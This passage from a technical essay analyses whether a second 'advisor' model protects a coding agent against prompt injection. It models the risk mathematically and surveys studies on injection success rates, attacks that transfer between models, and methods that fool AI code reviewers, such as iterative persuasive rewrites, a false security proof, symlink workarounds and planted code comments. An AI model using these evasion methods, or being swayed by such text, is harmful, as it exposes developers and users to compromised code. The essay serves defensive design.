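Let *p* be the chance that the executor follows the hostile text when it has no advisor, or when the advisor doesn't mention the text. The advisor endorses the text with probability *q*, and the executor then follows it with probability *r*. The advisor warns against the text with probability *w*, and a warning prevents a fraction *s* of the compromises that would otherwise happen.

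With an advisor, a compromise can follow an endorsement (*qr*), a warning that fails (*wp*(1 − *s*)) or silence ((1 − *q* − *w*)*p*). The total risk is

*qr* + *wp*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q* − *w*)*p* = *p* + *q*(*r* − *p*) − *wsp*.

Without an advisor the risk is *p*, so consultation helps when the risk that endorsements add, *q*(*r* − *p*), is less than the risk that warnings remove, *wsp*.

Suppose *p* = 0.05, *r* = 0.6, *w* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9. If the advisor endorses the text 1% of the time (*q* = 1%), the risk is about 3.3%. It rises to about 5.0% at *q* = 4% and about 8.3% at *q* = 10%. The break-even value of *q* is about 4.1%.

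That value falls quickly as the executor improves, because there are fewer compromises for the advisor's warnings to prevent, while its endorsements can still cause new ones. If *p* were 0.005 and the rest stayed the same, the advisor would improve security only if it endorsed hostile text less than 0.4% of the time.

All these values are illustrative, and no published experiment seems to have measured the five together for one executor and advisor. Researchers have measured *p* most often, though usually for planted orders rather than recommendations. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was 2.51% in coding tasks. The contestants could see the whole conversation,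 which a real attacker usually can't. But the rates count every failed draft, so a finished attack would succeed more often.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub once against each of five models. Four models never complied, and gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest, complied with eight. A model that never complied in 43 attempts could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 7%.

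The closest evidence for *r* is the drop in code-merging results that Robinson and colleagues found with a malicious advisor. The value of *s* is the hardest to support. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) cites research on human code review in which developers often acknowledged security concerns without fixing them, so 0.9 may be too high.

Both *r* and *s* depend on how much the executor defers to its advisor. Anthropic says that Claude generally follows the advice, but gives no figure. A prompt that tells the executor to take advice more seriously should raise both values and so magnify the advisor's effect, whether good or bad.

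### Two models with the same blind spots

The formula uses the same *p* whatever the advisor says. That would be right if whether a text fools the advisor were independent of whether it fools the executor. If the same texts fool both, the advisor mostly endorses attacks that would have succeeded anyway and mostly warns about attacks that would have failed.

To allow for this, let *p*ₑ be the executor's unaided chance of following the texts that the advisor endorses, and *p*𝓌 its chance of following those the advisor warns about. Consultation then changes the risk by *q*(*r* − *p*ₑ) − *wsp*𝓌. With *p*ₑ = 0.4, *p*𝓌 = 0.01 and the same overall *p* of 0.05, the risk is about 4.8% instead of 3.3% at *q* = 0.01, and about 6.6% instead of 8.3% at *q* = 0.10. Shared blind spots therefore reduce the advisor's effect on the risk, whether it lowers or raises it. The developer may still be more confident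 because two models agreed.

There is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

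Pairing models from different companies reduced shared mistakes only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' regression on HELM, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Accurate models, which a developer would most like to pair, are therefore the most likely to make the same mistakes.

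Random choice is a slightly unfair baseline, because people who write such questions include wrong answers that look right. But an attacker also tries to make a false report about retrykit look right. The 60% figure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviews of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of Opus found 56 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Opus together found 64, or 42.7%. If Opus and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, their combined total should have been about 96.

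The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The errors were also ordinary ones, not designed to deceive a reviewer. Song acknowledges problems with the data, including records of the same-model reviews that can't be checked against raw output. The findings reasonably support using a second company's model to catch more bugs, but offer much weaker support for relying on it against an attacker.

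### Attacks that work on both models

An attacker can look for text that works on both models. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all the others. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes.

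Tests in other settings found the same asymmetry. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studied instructions hidden in scientific papers to make AI reviewers score them higher. Text tuned on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek-Chat's scores by 2.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.2, while text tuned on DeepSeek-Chat raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15.

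This is fairly good news for the usual pairing of a weaker executor and a stronger advisor. If the attacker has tuned the issue comment only against the executor, it will probably not work on the advisor, which may warn the executor. If the attacker has tuned it against the advisor, it would probably have worked on the executor without the advisor's endorsement, so the endorsement adds less harm than the basic formula suggests. But an attacker who tunes the comment against the strongest model has a good chance of getting past both.

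Attacks don't always transfer so easily. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) found that injections against one leading model worked on another only 21% to 32% of the time when the models acted as judges. Contestants in the competition could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which committees of seven different models reduced attack success to as low as 10% to 19%, while attacks on individual defences succeeded 32% to 67% of the time. Using a committee of seven as an advisor would be expensive.

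### How attackers mislead reviewers

The values of *q* and *w* vary widely with the attacker's effort. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025), simple planted text changed a judge's verdict about 5% of the time, and text optimised against the judge did so more than 30% of the time.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, studied something closer to advice on code. They took 33 fixed vulnerabilities from 20 real projects, undid each fix and submitted the change to the project's AI reviewer, either Claude Code or the commercial service CodeRabbit. When the descriptions were neutral, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16.

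Crude persuasion didn't help. The researchers tried 264 combinations of stock claims, such as that an expert had written the code. Only one improved on the neutral result, and that success did not recur in five further reviews. In one rejection, Claude Code wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

They then had a language model rewrite the description after each rejection to answer the reviewer's objections. Within ten rewrites, 32 of the 33 changes passed. One description contained a false mathematical proof that the change could not expose data to unauthorised users, and the reviewer gave that change 10 out of 10 for security. Much like the false reports about retrykit, the descriptions contained arguments for the change but no orders to the reviewer.

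Newer reviewers resisted the same method far better. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 159 vulnerabilities, with up to five reviews for each. The method succeeded 8.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.3% against GPT-5.5. These reviewers could also run the code, which Alexopoulos and colleagues had not allowed, so the improvement may not come only from the models.

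Gong and colleagues' own attack changes the code instead of the description. In one case, the reviewer objected that a file server's path check let users read files outside the permitted directory. The attacker fixed the check as asked but still let users reach the same files through symbolic links. The reviewer tested the fix and approved the change. This method succeeded 20.8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 15.7% against GPT-5.5. When the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer, the rate against Sonnet 5 rose to 44.0%.

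Someone who posts an issue comment doesn't normally see the advisor's reply, so these five-round figures overestimate *q* for the retry case. Sonnet 5 approved 6.3% of the vulnerable changes in the first round, before the attacker got any feedback. An attacker who rehearses in private could still get that feedback.

### How reviewers catch attacks

Reviewers also stop attacks that an agent misses while it is working. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested attacks hidden in setup instructions. In all 120 runs, three Codex models detected an attack that relied on a planted error message. Hall and Engelbrecht's attack also used an error message, but it got past Claude Code. Without a security prompt, the Codex models never detected a second attack, but with the two most specific prompts they detected it 87% and 93% of the time.

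A third attack succeeded while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were setting up a project. When the user later asked for a quick security review of what they had installed, the same models caught the attack without help from a second model. For a malicious package, though, a review after installation may come too late.

Gong and colleagues also found that what the reviewer was told to check mattered. They retried the 33 vulnerabilities on which their attack had beaten Sonnet 5, with stricter reviews and five rounds for the attacker, as before. Giving the same instructions to the stronger Fable 5.1 stopped 18 attacks. Keeping Sonnet 5 but telling it to check whether the change removed the root cause stopped 23, at a little over half the cost. Five different setups each stopped between 18 and 29 attacks, and every attack failed against at least one of them.

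These gains are probably overstated. The researchers selected cases that the ordinary review had missed, and that review might have caught some of them on a second try. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' study, 24% to 34% of repeat reviews did not approve a change that had previously passed.

A warning is also of little use if the advisor gives one every time. In a separate test by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of files with a known vulnerability, but also 88% of the files in which developers had fixed the vulnerability. Some of the flags on fixed files pointed to other real bugs. An executor that received warnings this often would have good reason to ignore them, and *s* would fall. Gong and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because none of their 198 reviews of genuine fixes rejected the fix.

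One test also doesn't establish *w* for every kind of attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that detectors built for agents caught most injections in AgentDojo but missed most of those in another collection, BIPIA. PIGuard, which caught nearly everything in BIPIA, did much worse on the kind of text that agents read.

### What the advisor should see

An advisor that reads the full transcript, as Anthropic's always does, can see and point out that an unknown account suggested retrykit and that nobody has checked the package. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing a reviewer the evidence behind an action as well as the action itself, its target and its likely side effects. But the full transcript also includes the attacker's argument, and perhaps the executor's reasons for accepting it, so reading it can raise both *w* and *q*.

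Anthropic's rules for pairing models add to the problem of shared blind spots. An advisor must rank at least as high as the executor, so Claude Code accepts only Fable 5.1 as an advisor for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also recommends pairing Opus with Opus when "an independent check matters more than cost". A fresh run of the same model may well catch mistakes, but it has the same training, so adversarial text that worked on the first run could easily work on the second.

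A developer could instead show the advisor only the user's request and the proposed change. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested a similar restriction on their 32 successful attacks. Hiding the description restored detection in 16 cases, and also hiding the commit message and code comments restored it in 12 more. The remaining four changes had passed review even with a neutral description, so persuasion doesn't explain why they were missed.

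In the retry example, the advisor would see a request to fix a failing test and a change that adds an unfamiliar package to replace a few lines of code. It could object without having read the case for retrykit. The advisor's input would also have to exclude code comments, because they can mislead a reviewer's tools. In one attack, CodeRabbit searched for a function that makes text safe to display, found its name in a comment the attacker had planted, and approved the change.

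The restricted view has drawbacks. The advisor wouldn't know that a stranger had recommended the package. It also couldn't see a setup command that left no trace in the change, or help with a diagnosis before the executor had written anything. Hiding the attacker's arguments does nothing against Gong and colleagues' method, because the flaw is in the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the restriction only on attacks, so they don't show how it affects reviews of honest changes.

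Song's results suggest that an advisor from another vendor has partly different blind spots. An attacker who prepared for one company's model may also not have prepared for the other's. This advantage is modest, since Friendly Fire worked unchanged on both Claude Code and Codex. It may disappear if the developer chooses a cheap model. In Song's test, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than a fresh session of the original model. If the other vendor's model can open files or search the web, it may also find hostile text that the executor never read.

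Developers of such tools have chosen what the advisor reads separately from which vendor supplies it. Trail of Bits also shows its outside reviewers new files that version control isn't yet tracking, and has Claude Code summarise two reviews "without turning agreement into proof". Claude Marketplaces lists codex-advisor, a community plugin that sends Codex the symptoms and the area to examine but withholds the executor's theory of the cause because, according to its developer, a reviewer who is given a cause tends to confirm it. A new subagent without the session's history then judges each of Codex's findings.

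In the retry case, Codex would receive the failing test and its error message, but not the theory that the hand-written code caused the failure and that retrykit would fix it. To leave that out, the executor would have to identify it as a theory, which is harder if it has already treated the comment as fact.

A developer can also have an advisor with the full transcript help with the diagnosis, then have a model from another vendor review the change, seeing only the change and the user's request. The second model may still miss a flaw in the code, but the issue comment can't influence it directly. If it objects to retrykit, the package the first advisor recommended, the developer has a specific reason to inspect that package before merging.
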